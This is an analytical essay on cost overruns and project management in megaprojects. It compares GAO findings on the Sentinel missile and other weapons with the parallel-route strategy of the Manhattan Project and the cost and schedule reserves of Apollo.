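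The KC-46A, a tanker aircraft that refuels others in flight, is a less clear-cut case. By January 2026 the Air Force had bought 173 and received 101, although the refuelling boom and the camera system used to guide it still needed replacements. Operators using the original cameras may scratch the coating of stealth aircraft. The programme office says that accepting tankers while fixing them is the fastest and cheapest way to full capability. It may be right, since a flawed tanker can still deliver fuel. Checking this would require comparing the cost of the repairs with the value of having the tankers early, and GAO's assessment does not give those figures.

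The Navy cut its order for Constellation-class frigates from 20 ships to two in November 2025, after years of unstable design. GAO had earlier recommended that the Navy check whether the design would be complete before it began building the second ship.

Sentinel's designers started work before the silo requirements were settled, but the Air Force changed its plans before converting the silos in the missile fields, so engineers have to redo drawings and plans rather than tear out concrete. Most of the harm so far has been delay and a less credible estimate.

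### Why programmes start early

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) attributes premature starts largely to the way the Pentagon gets its money. Officials have to secure long-term funding for a weapon early, sometimes before they know what the military needs. This gives them a reason to sign large development contracts quickly, because another programme may take any money they haven't committed. Success is often measured by how much money is spent rather than by whether weapons are delivered. GAO uses the term "fail slow" for the result, in which a troubled programme keeps its funding for years before anyone ends it. The Air Force, for example, spent more than $7 billion and 13 years on a control system for GPS satellites before its acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

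This account fits the pattern of early starts but is harder to prove for any one programme. Rogers attributed Sentinel's premature designs to the need for speed, and officials under pressure to replace old missiles might have hurried even with a more flexible budget.

GAO recommends that the Pentagon copy successful companies, which fund a product in stages and spend more only as it shows progress. They first build the simplest product that customers would find useful, using technologies that already work and leaving immature ones for a later version. They test it with users, improve it and regularly review the business case. Under this system, Sentinel's managers might have received money to survey silos and build one prototype before Congress saw a price for all 450 silos.

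GAO based this advice on the product-development practices of 14 companies, which it selected partly because they were known for innovation and financial success. Failed companies may have used much the same practices, and a study of successful companies alone would not reveal it. The advice suits some weapons better than others. A company can release a basic product and improve it after customers complain, but a nuclear missile has to be dependable from its first day on duty. Sentinel's officials told GAO that they preferred to deliver the system in increments because of its deterrence mission. The recommendation to start only with mature technology, or to develop immature technology separately, depends less on the comparison with companies, and the Pentagon agreed to it.

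### How much of the growth has other causes

In February 2026 Sentinel's managers dismissed GAO's latest concerns as out of date, according to Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026). Some cost increases have nothing to do with poor management. Orders for additional Ford-class aircraft carriers, which naturally raise total spending, were among the largest contributors to the latest rise. A new nuclear cruise missile became $347 million more expensive after the Air Force stretched its production by a year to ease short-term budget pressure.

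Changing the number ordered can also distort the Nunn-McCurdy test. If developing an aircraft costs $10 billion and building each one costs $100 million, an order for 100 has a unit cost of $200 million. If the government halves the order, the unit cost rises to $300 million. That is a 50 per cent increase and a critical breach, even though the aircraft has not become more expensive to develop or build.

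Inflation raises budgets, and GAO's 2025 assessment lists it alongside delays. GAO converts its figures to constant prices, which removes general inflation but not the extra cost when prices for construction or specialised parts rise faster than other prices.

These explanations account for little of the cost growth in Sentinel, which made up more than $36 billion of the $49.3 billion rise in the 2025 assessment. Its 81 per cent growth is measured in 2020 prices, so it excludes general inflation, and the planned number of missiles was the same in 2026 as in 2024. Faster inflation in construction may explain some of the growth. Officials also point to China's growing nuclear arsenal. A greater threat can justify a more capable missile, and it is a serious argument for continuing with Sentinel despite the cost. But it does not affect whether a new missile would fit silos built for an older,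 smaller one.

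## The Manhattan Project and paying for several routes at once

The Manhattan Project was the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, with help from Britain and Canada. Its managers committed to full-scale factories using technology far less mature than Sentinel's. They asked President Franklin Roosevelt for approval in December 1942, only two weeks after physicists achieved the first sustained nuclear chain reaction. Nobody had yet made more than a microscopic amount of plutonium, one of the two materials a bomb could use.

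### The plan of December 1942

The Military Policy Committee's *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942) is the closest thing the project has to an estimate from the time of the decision to build. Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the government's wartime research office, chaired the committee. The committee aimed for "one decidedly powerful bomb plus the ability to follow it up with others", which it thought might end the war if the enemy was already wavering.

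The committee put the cost of the whole programme at about $400 million, including the cost of running the plants, but warned that too much was unknown to give even an approximate figure. It saw an extremely small chance that production of one bomb a month would begin before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the end of June 1945. Roosevelt approved the plan on 28 December.

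Earlier estimates had varied widely. The ones in the table come from two official histories, the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) and the physicist Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which the government released just after the bombing of Hiroshima.

| Estimate | Expected cost | Expected date of a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| May 1941, American scientific review | – | Not before 1945 |
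| July 1941, British committee | – | In about two years |
| November 1941, American scientific review | $50–100 million, for separating uranium only | – |
| March 1942, Bush | – | 1944 |
| May 1942, James Conant, Bush's deputy | $500 million, for five production methods | – |
| December 1942, Military Policy Committee | $400 million | First half of 1945 |
| Outcome | $2.2 billion | July 1945 |

The cost overrun from the December 1942 estimate was 450 per cent. American consumer prices rose by only about a tenth between 1942 and 1945, so it was still around 400 per cent in constant prices. That is four times the average for dams. (The Department of Energy's *Final Approval to Build the Bomb* says that Bush's report itemised $500 million, which would reduce the overrun to 340 per cent, but the total in the report is $400 million.)

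The forecast of the date was much more accurate. The first test, on 16 July 1945, came 16 days after the end of the period in which the committee had seen a good chance of a bomb. The most accurate early forecast of the date, from May 1941, had disappointed Bush because it gave him little reason to expect a weapon in time. Output was lower than planned. Bush had told Roosevelt to expect enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945, and the project had used three by 9 August.

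By the standards used for a railway, the plan failed badly on cost. Whether the project reached its goal depends on which goal. It met the technical one, producing a working weapon in time for use in the war. In 1942 the committee feared that Germany was six months to a year ahead, but Germany surrendered without a bomb ten weeks before the first test. By then the project's purpose had shifted. In April 1945 General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, described the bomb as a likely decisive factor in ending the war sooner and saving American lives (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). In August the United States dropped one bomb on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki, killing more than 100,000 people, and Japan surrendered within days. Historians still disagree about how much the bombs contributed to the surrender.

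### Several ways to make the material

The hardest industrial task was producing the explosive material. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can fuel a bomb, and chemists cannot separate it because it behaves the same chemically as the rest. Plutonium has to be made in a nuclear reactor and then extracted from intensely radioactive fuel. Smyth reports that in May 1942 Conant counted five methods that seemed about equally likely to succeed: three for separating uranium and two for making plutonium, each using a different type of reactor.

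Conant recommended keeping all five methods, because anyone who dropped some of them might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". This is the parallel approach, in which managers develop several solutions to one problem at once because nobody knows which will work. The project's managers had hoped to narrow the choice to one or two methods within six months, but by December they had given up only the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing because of severe vibration.

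Experts disagreed on how to rank the remaining methods. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium as a gas through a porous barrier, while the electromagnetic method separates uranium with large magnets. In November 1942 the project's scientific committee ranked gaseous diffusion behind both the reactor and the electromagnetic method. Weeks later a panel of engineers ranked gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small electromagnetic plant. Conant objected that a diffusion plant would produce nothing useful until all of it was running, while an electromagnetic plant might supply some material early. They compromised on a medium-sized electromagnetic plant.

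The managers also overlapped research, design and construction. In October 1942 Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for one bomb. He expected them to say within 25 or 50 per cent, but they said within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Even so, the project built full-scale plants and skipped most of the pilot plants that would normally have come first.

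Skipping that stage caused trouble at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the uranium plants were built. Groves had to shut down the first electromagnetic unit in December 1943 because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted its magnet coils, which went back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. The gaseous diffusion building, half a mile long, went up before anyone could make a satisfactory barrier for it. That plant cost $500 million, against a 1942 estimate of $150 million, so much of the project's overrun came from underestimating the cost of individual plants, not just from paying for several.

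### Three uranium plants in series

By the spring of 1944, neither uranium plant was enriching the metal enough. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, then suggested adding thermal diffusion, which uses heat to separate the two kinds of uranium. The Department of Energy dates his suggestion to late April, while *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) dates it to June.

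Thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium enough for a bomb, but Oppenheimer realised that it could enrich it slightly and so give the electromagnetic plant a better starting material. Groves had already decided in 1943 that the gaseous diffusion plant should do only part of the enrichment and leave the rest to the electromagnetic plant. He now gave a contractor 90 days to bring a thermal diffusion plant into operation, using steam from a nearly finished power station meant for gaseous diffusion. Once all three plants were working, the managers compared different sequences. By April 1945 they had confirmed that the best was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant.

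At Oak Ridge, managers combined rival methods, added one they had previously rejected and moved resources between them. Lenfle, who studies the management of innovation, thinks earlier writers missed the significance of this change, treating parallel routes as competitors from which a manager eventually picks the best. Lenfle writes that feeding one process into another very probably saved the uranium route.

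The plants could work in series because the only thing each had to pass to the next was partly enriched uranium. Most rival designs, such as those for aircraft, cannot be combined so easily.

Luck also played a part, because the Manhattan Project had rejected a method it later needed. The project's scientists had considered thermal diffusion in 1940 and decided it was not worth pursuing, and in 1942 Bush and Conant thought it would take too long. The method survived because the US Navy, which Roosevelt had excluded from the bomb project, paid the chemist Philip Abelson to develop it for the Navy's own work on nuclear-powered submarines. By 1944 he was building a plant with 100 separation columns in Philadelphia, and the contractor at Oak Ridge had a tested design to copy 21 times.

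### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos also pursued several bomb designs. Its first priority was the gun design, which drew on long experience with artillery. The scientists expected it to work with either uranium or plutonium. A small group worked on implosion as a backup for the plutonium bomb, although the method was harder and nobody had used it in a weapon. An even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, although Oppenheimer knew it could not be ready during the war.

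The first plutonium made in a reactor reached the laboratory in April 1944. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in the tiny samples that scientists had made earlier with a particle accelerator. Measurements continued until July, when the laboratory's leaders concluded that the gun design would never work with plutonium. The project could still use that design with uranium, which was in short supply, but it had no design for the plutonium it expected to have in plenty.

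The small group that had been working on implosion since 1943 helped solve this problem. A second type of reactor would not have, because its plutonium would have had much the same flaw. A backup protects a project only if it covers the part that fails, which here was the match between the material and the design.

Within two weeks Oppenheimer had reorganised the laboratory around implosion. The uranium gun needed only routine engineering by then, so he could move people away from it. In a letter to Groves on 18 July, he proposed winding down the plutonium gun so that the laboratory could return to it at any time in the following month without losing more than a month. He wanted this option because the measurements were new and he thought their interpretation might be wrong.

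Such frequent changes can leave specialists unsure what their work is for. Los Alamos held a weekly meeting where scientists learned how their work fitted together. Elsewhere in the project, many workers did not know what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. The laboratory probably settled the final implosion design at the end of February 1945. So much remained uncertain that Groves reluctantly agreed to use scarce material in a full test, which took place on 16 July.

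### Spare tubes at Hanford

The project made its plutonium in reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The chemical company DuPont and scientists in Chicago designed the reactors, each a block of graphite with horizontal tubes for uranium fuel and cooling water. The physicists calculated that about 1,500 tubes would be enough. DuPont's engineers, who were used to leaving a margin in chemical plants, provided for 2,004, although the extra tubes added cost and work.

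Operators started the first full-scale reactor in late September 1944. Within hours its power began to fall, and it eventually shut down. Some hours later the chain reaction could start again, but it faded once more. The physicists traced the problem to a form of xenon, a gas created when uranium splits. The xenon absorbed the neutrons that keep the reaction going, then decayed and let the reaction recover. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power for anyone to notice the effect.

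More fuel would supply more neutrons, and the reactor had spare tubes to hold it. The operators loaded them, and the reactor reached full power in early 1945. With only 1,500 tubes, DuPont would have had to modify or rebuild three reactors that were finished or well under way.

The extra third of capacity is an example of slack, spare resources that let a project absorb surprises. Some would say this surprise was foreseeable. The physicist John Wheeler, who worked with DuPont, had worried that some product of the reaction might absorb neutrons. According to the Department of Energy, the DuPont engineer Crawford Greenewalt had also worried in early 1943 that the design left a margin of only about 1 per cent for keeping the reaction going. But neither could have said which substance would cause trouble or how many tubes would be needed to overcome it. The spare tubes could make up for a loss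 of neutrons from any source, up to a certain size.

### When parallel routes pay

The benefit of parallel routes is easiest to calculate if each has the same chance of success, p, and they succeed or fail independently. The chance that at least one of n routes works is then:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each route has a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64 per cent with two routes, 78 per cent with three and 87 per cent with four. Each new route adds less than the one before, because it matters only if all the others fail. This fits Lenfle's report that in the 1950s economists at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, found that extra routes quickly lose value beyond three or four.

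The right number of routes also depends on what success is worth. Suppose each route costs $100 million and success is worth $1 billion. A third route raises the chance of success by 14.4 percentage points, which is worth $144 million, so it justifies its cost. A fourth adds only 8.6 points, worth $86 million, which is less than it costs. If success is worth $5 billion, the same calculation justifies six routes. Conant made a similar argument in 1942, without numbers. If the bomb would decide the war, he reasoned, there was virtually no limit to what the country should spend on it, but nobody yet knew how effective it would be.

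A manager with plenty of time can try the routes one after another and stop when one works. If three routes each take two years and have a 40 per cent chance, the eventual chance of success is still 78 per cent. The manager pays for an average of 1.96 routes (1 + 0.6 + 0.36) instead of three, but the search can take six years, and the chance of success within the first two is only 40 per cent. Trying all three at once costs more but gives the 78 per cent chance within two years. The RAND economist Richard Nelson, who used the Manhattan Project as an example in 1959, recommended parallel routes only when managers know too little to choose and cannot wait. If they had time, he thought they should do more research before starting development.

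These results assume that the routes fail independently, but real routes often share a cause of failure. The table below keeps each route's overall chance of success at 40 per cent but assumes that a common problem may defeat all of them. If that problem has a 30 per cent chance of occurring, each route must have a 57 per cent chance of working when it does not occur (0.4 / 0.7). The chance that at least one of three routes works is then 0.7 × (1 − 0.43³), or 64 per cent.

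| Number of routes | No shared cause of failure | 30% chance of shared failure | 50% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 57% | 48% |
| 3 | 78% | 64% | 50% |
| 4 | 87% | 68% | 50% |

If a shared problem would make every route fail, adding routes cannot raise the chance of success above the chance that the problem does not occur. When the problem has a 50 per cent chance of occurring, a second route adds only 8 percentage points to the chance of success.

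The Manhattan Project's uranium plants shared at least two such risks. The first was that uranium-235 might not explode, which would make all of them useless. In 1942 the panel of engineers reported that physicists thought it at least 95 per cent likely to explode. The second was that a bomb might need more material than expected. In July 1943 Oppenheimer warned that it would need three times as much as earlier estimated, which made every plant too small. Groves responded by doubling the electromagnetic complex. Plutonium offered some protection from problems with uranium, but both routes depended on the same laboratory to turn the material into a weapon.

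In another respect, the formula undervalues the work at Oak Ridge, because it counts each route as a complete success or a complete failure. By that measure, both uranium plants were failing in the spring of 1944, and thermal diffusion would have failed too. Their partial results were still useful because one plant's output could be fed into another.

With hindsight, the project might have managed with fewer routes. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and the gun design, so the uranium route alone would have produced a weapon in the summer of 1945. But it would not have produced a second one quickly, and the committee had wanted the ability to follow up. The plutonium route supplied the bombs used in the July test and at Nagasaki. Relying on uranium alone would also have been a serious gamble, because that route came close to failure in 1944.

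### Lenfle and Loch on the origins of project control

In textbook project management today, managers define the goal and the design at the outset, divide the work into stages and hold a formal review before each new stage. Britain's successive business cases follow the same principle. Lenfle and Loch (2010), in *Lost Roots*, argue that the Manhattan Project worked in nearly the opposite way, although many people trace this discipline back to it.

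Lenfle and Loch describe the famous American projects of the 1940s and 1950s as missions that went beyond what was possible when they began. Managers could not specify the solution in advance, so they tried several in parallel and changed each one as they learned. The emphasis on control came later, with the reforms of Robert McNamara, who became US defence secretary in 1961. The Pentagon and the space agency NASA wrote the phased approach into their rules, and a professional body, the Project Management Institute, made it the standard that new managers learned. Lenfle and Loch think this has confined the profession to carrying out moderately new projects whose goals are already clear.

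Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* quotes writers who say that experienced managers at their seminars react with distaste to the real story of the project. The blog applies the argument to current American defence research, suggesting that overlapping work on new weapons, such as very fast missiles, can be a sensible way to discover what works, even though critics call it duplication.

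The evidence from Oak Ridge and Los Alamos supports Lenfle and Loch on the main point. No phased plan would have let Groves order a diffusion plant before a suitable barrier existed, or add a rejected process two years after approval. But the contrast with phased planning can be overstated, because the project also strictly limited changes to some parts of the work, often in the same month that it was exploring options in others. Groves gave the Chicago scientists a week to choose a reactor design and told them that even a wrong decision was better than none. Engineers fixed the design of the electromagnetic plant in March 1943, and in July 1944 Groves refused to alter the finished units because there was no time.

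Despite this history, phased control can still be right for a railway. HS2 suffered because builders started before the design was mature, and a government cannot sensibly build three lines to Birmingham and keep the best. Surveys and design work could have removed much of the uncertainty at modest cost, and Britain was not racing an enemy to finish. Nelson's advice to do more research when time allows supports the same remedy as phased control. For Sentinel, too, inspecting more silos would have been far cheaper than developing a second missile.

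### Priority, money and authority

The parallel approach worked for the bomb under conditions that few projects have. The Military Policy Committee warned in 1942 that without the highest priority for materials, equipment and staff it could not predict a date, and that the delays might make the project pointless as a wartime effort. The project got most of what its leaders asked for. When copper was short, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to make conductors for the electromagnetic plant. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using a seventh of the electricity generated in the country. Even so, the electromagnetic plant still struggled to get enough electronic parts and skilled workers.

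Money was almost unlimited, so Groves could usually fund a second method without underfunding the first. This matters because the formula for parallel routes holds only if adding one does not weaken the others. Suppose a company can fund one route properly, with a 40 per cent chance of success, or divide the same budget among three, each with a 15 per cent chance. The chance that at least one of the three succeeds is 39 per cent, so the company gains nothing by dividing the budget.

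The government also took on the financial risk. The committee recommended that the government pay all of the contractors' costs and protect them against claims for damage, because the hazards were unpredictable. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar above its costs. The NHS suppliers, by contrast, agreed to fixed prices for systems whose requirements were unsettled. A fixed price would have made little sense for a plant when the estimate of its required output might be wrong by a factor of ten, but paying all of a contractor's costs removes much of its incentive to keep them down.

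A few people had the authority to change course. Groves took charge in September 1942 and within two days moved to buy the Tennessee site, which his predecessor had put off for further study. He and Oppenheimer were among the handful who understood the whole project, and Lenfle considers such powerful central management indispensable. Someone has to compare the routes, notice when they can be combined and move people between them. The managers could also call on several Nobel laureates and some of the country's largest manufacturers.

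Secrecy strengthened that authority. The Department of Energy notes that secrecy let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics, as long as the White House supported him. Bush had warned Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would ruin the project's secrecy. About 3,000 people at Oak Ridge had to leave their homes within weeks. Secrecy kept local inquiries and public cost reviews from slowing the project, but it also meant that few outsiders could question whether the project was worth continuing.

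Lenfle does not think the wartime setting limits his findings, because managers in many fields face unforeseeable uncertainty and plentiful resources only made the full range of strategies visible. His argument is reasonable as an account of what managers can do, but it is weaker as evidence of how often the approach succeeds. He studied a single project, which he chose partly because it was a famous breakthrough, and other crash programmes have failed.

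Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, accept part of this objection. They concede that the same methods might not repeat some of the successes of the 1940s and 1950s, because managers of projects that served national priorities had fewer competing interests to satisfy. They still think some of the techniques would improve large projects today. Keeping a small team on a backup design, as Oppenheimer did, takes far less money and political power than building rival factories.

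## Apollo and a deadline protected by reserves

Apollo was the American programme that landed the first people on the Moon, on 20 July 1969. Like the Manhattan Project, it had a goal nobody had reached before, but NASA pursued it in public, on budgets Congress voted every year. On 25 May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back safely "before this decade is out". According to NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight*, the United States then had 15 minutes' experience of human spaceflight.

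NASA beat the deadline by five months. Whether it kept to its budget is harder to say, because people in Washington were quoting several very different estimates in 1961.

### From $7 billion to $20 billion

*Double It, Double It Again, and Again, and Once More* (Pielke, 2011) and The Strategist both quote the best-known account of the estimates, which comes from a paper by Glen Butts and Ken Linton. Butts and Linton write that NASA's estimators put the cost at close to $7 billion in 1961. Managers padded the figure to between $10 billion and $12 billion before giving it to James Webb, the head of NASA. Within hours, Webb applied an "administrator's discount" to his agency's ability to predict costs and sent Vice President Lyndon Johnson a figure of $20 billion.

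The writer Piers Bizony gives a different account, according to *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*. He says the first estimate was $10 billion, and Webb complained that his staff had assumed "everything's going to work every time". The staff raised the estimate to $13 billion, and Webb told Congress to expect more than $20 billion.

The historical record is more complicated than either story. The figures below come from Logsdon's *Project Apollo*; Seamans's *Project Apollo* (2005), a memoir by NASA's general manager at the time; and the history *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*.

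| Date | Source of the estimate | What it covered | Estimate, in $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1960 | President Eisenhower's science advisers | Apollo spacecraft and a landing | 34–46 |
| February 1961 | NASA group led by George Low | A landing between 1968 and 1971 | 7 |
| 14 April 1961 | Hugh Dryden, Webb's deputy | A crash programme to catch up with the Soviet Union | up to 40 |
| 14 April 1961 | Webb | A landing | more than 20 |
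| 22 April 1961 | NASA, for Johnson's review | All of NASA's work to 1970, with a landing in 1967 | 33.7 |
| 16 June 1961 | NASA group led by William Fleming | A landing in 1967 | 12 |

The $7 billion in the story must be Low's estimate. The $12 billion matches Fleming's, but Fleming finished three weeks after Kennedy's speech, and Johnson had sent Kennedy his recommendations on 8 May. If Webb increased Fleming's figure, he did so too late for Johnson's review. He had also quoted Kennedy more than $20 billion two months earlier, if *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities* is right, but in Logsdon's account of the April meeting a different official gave a different number. The story's sequence of events is therefore doubtful, but the histories support its main point, that Webb used a much higher figure than his engineers had calculated.

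Webb had good reason to raise the estimate. Seamans says that Low's group left out Gemini, a programme of practice flights in Earth orbit, and greatly underestimated the cost of facilities and operations. Webb's figure was 67 per cent above Fleming's estimate and almost three times Low's. The increase worked like the uplift in reference class forecasting, but there were no finished Moon programmes to calculate it from. Webb had once run the federal budget office, and he seems to have relied on his experience of how such estimates turn out.

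A large reserve can also prevent a project from starting. Eisenhower refused to pay for a Moon landing after seeing his advisers' estimate, and Kennedy at first thought Webb's figure was too high. Kennedy changed his mind after the Soviet Union put the first man in orbit and an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed in the same week. The promoters of a railway cannot expect events like these to get an honest estimate accepted.

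### The final cost and the overrun

Estimates of Apollo's cost differ by billions of dollars. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, rebuilt the spending year by year from NASA's budget submissions to Congress. He found that spacecraft, rockets, development and operations cost $20.6 billion. Construction, salaries and the tracking network bring the total to $25.8 billion, within 2 per cent of what NASA reported to Congress in 1973. Gemini and the robotic probes that surveyed the Moon raise it to $28 billion.

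| Baseline | Overrun on direct costs ($20.6 billion) | Overrun on all of Apollo ($25.8 billion) | Overrun including Gemini and probes ($28 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low's group, $7 billion | 194% | 269% | 300% |
| Fleming's group, $12 billion | 72% | 115% | 133% |
| Webb, $20 billion | 3% | 29% | 40% |

These percentages still include inflation. Converting each year of Dreier's series to 1961 prices with the US consumer price index reduces the total from $25.8 billion to $22.9 billion, and the overrun on Webb's figure to 15 per cent. The total also covers the landings after the first. By the end of June 1969, three weeks before the first landing, NASA had committed $21.8 billion, or almost exactly $20 billion in 1961 prices.

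The match is partly luck, because Webb's estimate was a round number and nobody recorded exactly what it covered. Consumer prices are also a poor guide to the cost of rockets. Still, Apollo's final cost was far closer to Webb's estimate than the Manhattan Project's was to its 1942 estimate.

Webb's reserve was his high cost estimate, which gave him room to spend more than his engineers had predicted without the public embarrassment that Sentinel's managers faced. He still had to ask Congress for each year's budget, and for the 1964 fiscal year he received $0.6 billion less than NASA had requested. According to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, he deliberately stretched the estimates so that NASA could finish even if Congress cut its requests. At one point in 1963 he projected more than $35 billion for the whole agency through 1970. That year, *Where No Man Has Gone Before* reports, people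 put Apollo's probable cost at between $20 billion and $40 billion, and Congress began to resist.

### Two years between the target and the promise

Webb also added a reserve to the schedule. The draft of Kennedy's speech promised a landing in 1967. Seamans recalls that Webb telephoned Kennedy's speechwriter to object that the commitment was too bold, and that they compromised on "within the decade". NASA kept planning for a first attempt in late 1967, two years before the public deadline.

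The landing came 98 months after the speech. That was 24 per cent longer than NASA's working target of about 79 months, but 5 per cent shorter than the 103 months allowed by the public deadline.

NASA used up some of this time by starting before it had a design. In November 1961 it chose North American Aviation to build the main spacecraft, almost a year before it decided how the spacecraft would travel to the Moon. By the following spring the company's cost estimate had risen substantially. HS2 and the NHS programme made the same mistake, but NASA had two years to recover from it.

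### Lunar orbit rendezvous

NASA's engineers considered three main ways of reaching the Moon. A single enormous rocket called Nova could send a complete spacecraft straight to the surface and back. Smaller rockets could instead launch the spacecraft in pieces for astronauts to join in Earth orbit. In the third method, lunar orbit rendezvous, the main spacecraft would stay in orbit around the Moon while a small lander took two astronauts down and brought them back to it.

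The third method saves fuel because the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home never go down to the surface. Landing from lunar orbit and climbing back requires a total change of speed of about 4 kilometres per second. If the engine's exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, the rocket equation gives the starting mass for each kilogram that makes the round trip:

starting mass / final mass = e^(4/3) ≈ 3.8

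Every kilogram taken down and back therefore needs about 2.8 kilograms of fuel, ignoring the weight of tanks and engines, while a kilogram left in orbit needs none. Seamans quotes a June 1961 NASA study that found the method might halve the weight a rocket had to send to the Moon.

That study nevertheless recommended assembly in Earth orbit. If two spacecraft failed to meet there, the astronauts could come home, but if they failed to meet near the Moon, the astronauts would be stranded. John Houbolt, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, thought his colleagues were overlooking the best option and wrote directly to Seamans in November 1961, bypassing several layers of management. Low thought Houbolt was largely right, and the Houston centre came to support his method in early 1962. In June Wernher von Braun, whose rocket centre had been working on assembly in Earth orbit, surprised his staff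 by choosing Houbolt's method as the most likely to succeed within the decade.

Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, still objected. He argued that the Saturn V would have no weight to spare if the spacecraft needed more radiation shielding, and he doubted that the method was the best one for the wider space programme. Webb admitted to Kennedy that nobody could prove the choice right in advance, but he wanted a decision to protect the schedule. NASA made the choice final on 7 November 1962.

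NASA compared several methods on paper but built the hardware for only one, unlike the managers at Oak Ridge, who built rival plants. NASA could commit to one method partly because it faced less uncertainty than they did. Low's group had concluded in 1961 that a landing required no invention or breakthrough. NASA also reduced the main risk separately, by practising rendezvous and docking in ten crewed Gemini flights during 1965 and 1966.

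### Testing the whole rocket at once

By September 1963 the two years of spare time had apparently gone. George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, had asked two experienced engineers from outside Apollo to assess the programme. They told him that the first landing attempt was likely in late 1971 and that the programme would have cost about $24 billion by then. Seamans found their briefing unsatisfactory, and Logsdon cites accounts that Seamans asked for the material to be destroyed. Mueller acted on the forecast, and within five weeks he had changed how NASA would test its rockets.

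Von Braun's engineers had always tested rockets in steps. They first flew the bottom stage with dummy stages on top, then replaced the dummies one at a time. Mueller ordered "all-up" tests instead, in which the first flight used only working stages and carried a complete spacecraft.

In a simple model, a rocket has three stages with F hidden faults in total, and each fault ruins one flight before engineers find and repair it. Testing in steps takes three successful flights and F failures, or 3 + F flights. Testing the whole rocket at once takes one successful flight and F failures, or 1 + F, so it saves two flights however many faults there are.

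All-up testing uses fewer stages than testing in steps if there are fewer than three faults, and more if there are more than three. Every all-up flight uses three working stages, for a total of 3 + 3F, where F is the number of faults. Testing in steps uses 6 + 2F if the faults are spread evenly. The model also assumes that engineers can trace a fault when every stage is new, but easier tracing is a strong reason for testing in steps.

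Mueller reduced the planned number of uncrewed Saturn V flights from six to three, and NASA flew two. The first, in November 1967, went well. On the second, in April 1968, two second-stage engines shut down early and the third stage failed to restart. Engineers repaired the faults, and the next Saturn V carried three astronauts to the Moon. Von Braun's staff had greeted Mueller's order with disbelief, but von Braun later said that NASA could not have landed as early as 1969 without it. His view of the schedule is persuasive, but two test flights were too few to establish how reliable the rocket was.

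### Change control and rehearsals

When the work peaked in 1965, contractors had about 376,700 people working for NASA, which had some 34,000 staff of its own. Any contractor could cause problems for the others by improving its own part. If Grumman, which built the lander, made the cabin a kilogram heavier, the lander would need almost 3 kilograms more fuel. North American's spacecraft would then need more fuel to slow the heavier lander down at the Moon, and the Saturn V would have to lift all the extra weight.

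NASA dealt with this through change control. Once engineers had agreed a design, nobody could alter it until a board had examined the effect on weight, cost, schedule and neighbouring parts. The method was part of the systems engineering that Mueller had practised on the Minuteman missile. He could enforce it because a 1963 reorganisation made the heads of the Apollo centres report to him. Managers often credit change control with much of Apollo's success. That is plausible, but nobody can compare Apollo with a Moon programme that lacked it. Even with change control, the lander was overweight and well behind schedule in 1966.

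NASA also arranged its missions so that each tested something the next one needed. Robotic probes went first. One astronomer had warned that a lander might sink into deep dust, and in June 1966 an uncrewed Surveyor probe landed without difficulty. The crewed flights followed the same principle:

| Mission | Date | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 7 | October 1968 | The main spacecraft, in Earth orbit |
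| Apollo 8 | December 1968 | The journey to lunar orbit and back, without a lander |
| Apollo 9 | March 1969 | The lander, in Earth orbit |
| Apollo 10 | May 1969 | The whole mission except the landing itself |
| Apollo 11 | July 1969 | The landing |

NASA was willing to change the order of its test flights. It had meant to test the lander on Apollo 8, but the lander was late. Low proposed sending the main spacecraft to the Moon without it, so the crew could test navigation and communications there while Grumman finished the lander.

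### The fire of January 1967

On 27 January 1967 the first Apollo crew, Gus Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a countdown in their spacecraft on top of an unfuelled rocket. A fire broke out in the cabin, and all three died within a minute.

Investigators never identified the exact source of the fire but thought a wiring fault was most likely. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly more than atmospheric pressure, in which nylon netting and other ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. NASA had not treated the test as dangerous because the rocket held no fuel. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, said he would have entered the spacecraft that day without concern.

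Engineers designed a new hatch that opened outwards in seconds. They replaced most of the flammable material, protected the wiring and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen for launch. The first crewed flight, due in February 1967, took place 20 months late.

Apollo still met its deadline, but not because of Webb's financial reserve. In December 1966, weeks before the fire, Webb had told von Braun that NASA had "no financial margins" left. By Dreier's figures, Apollo's spending fell from $3.4 billion to $3.0 billion in the year after the fire, even as engineers were redesigning the spacecraft.

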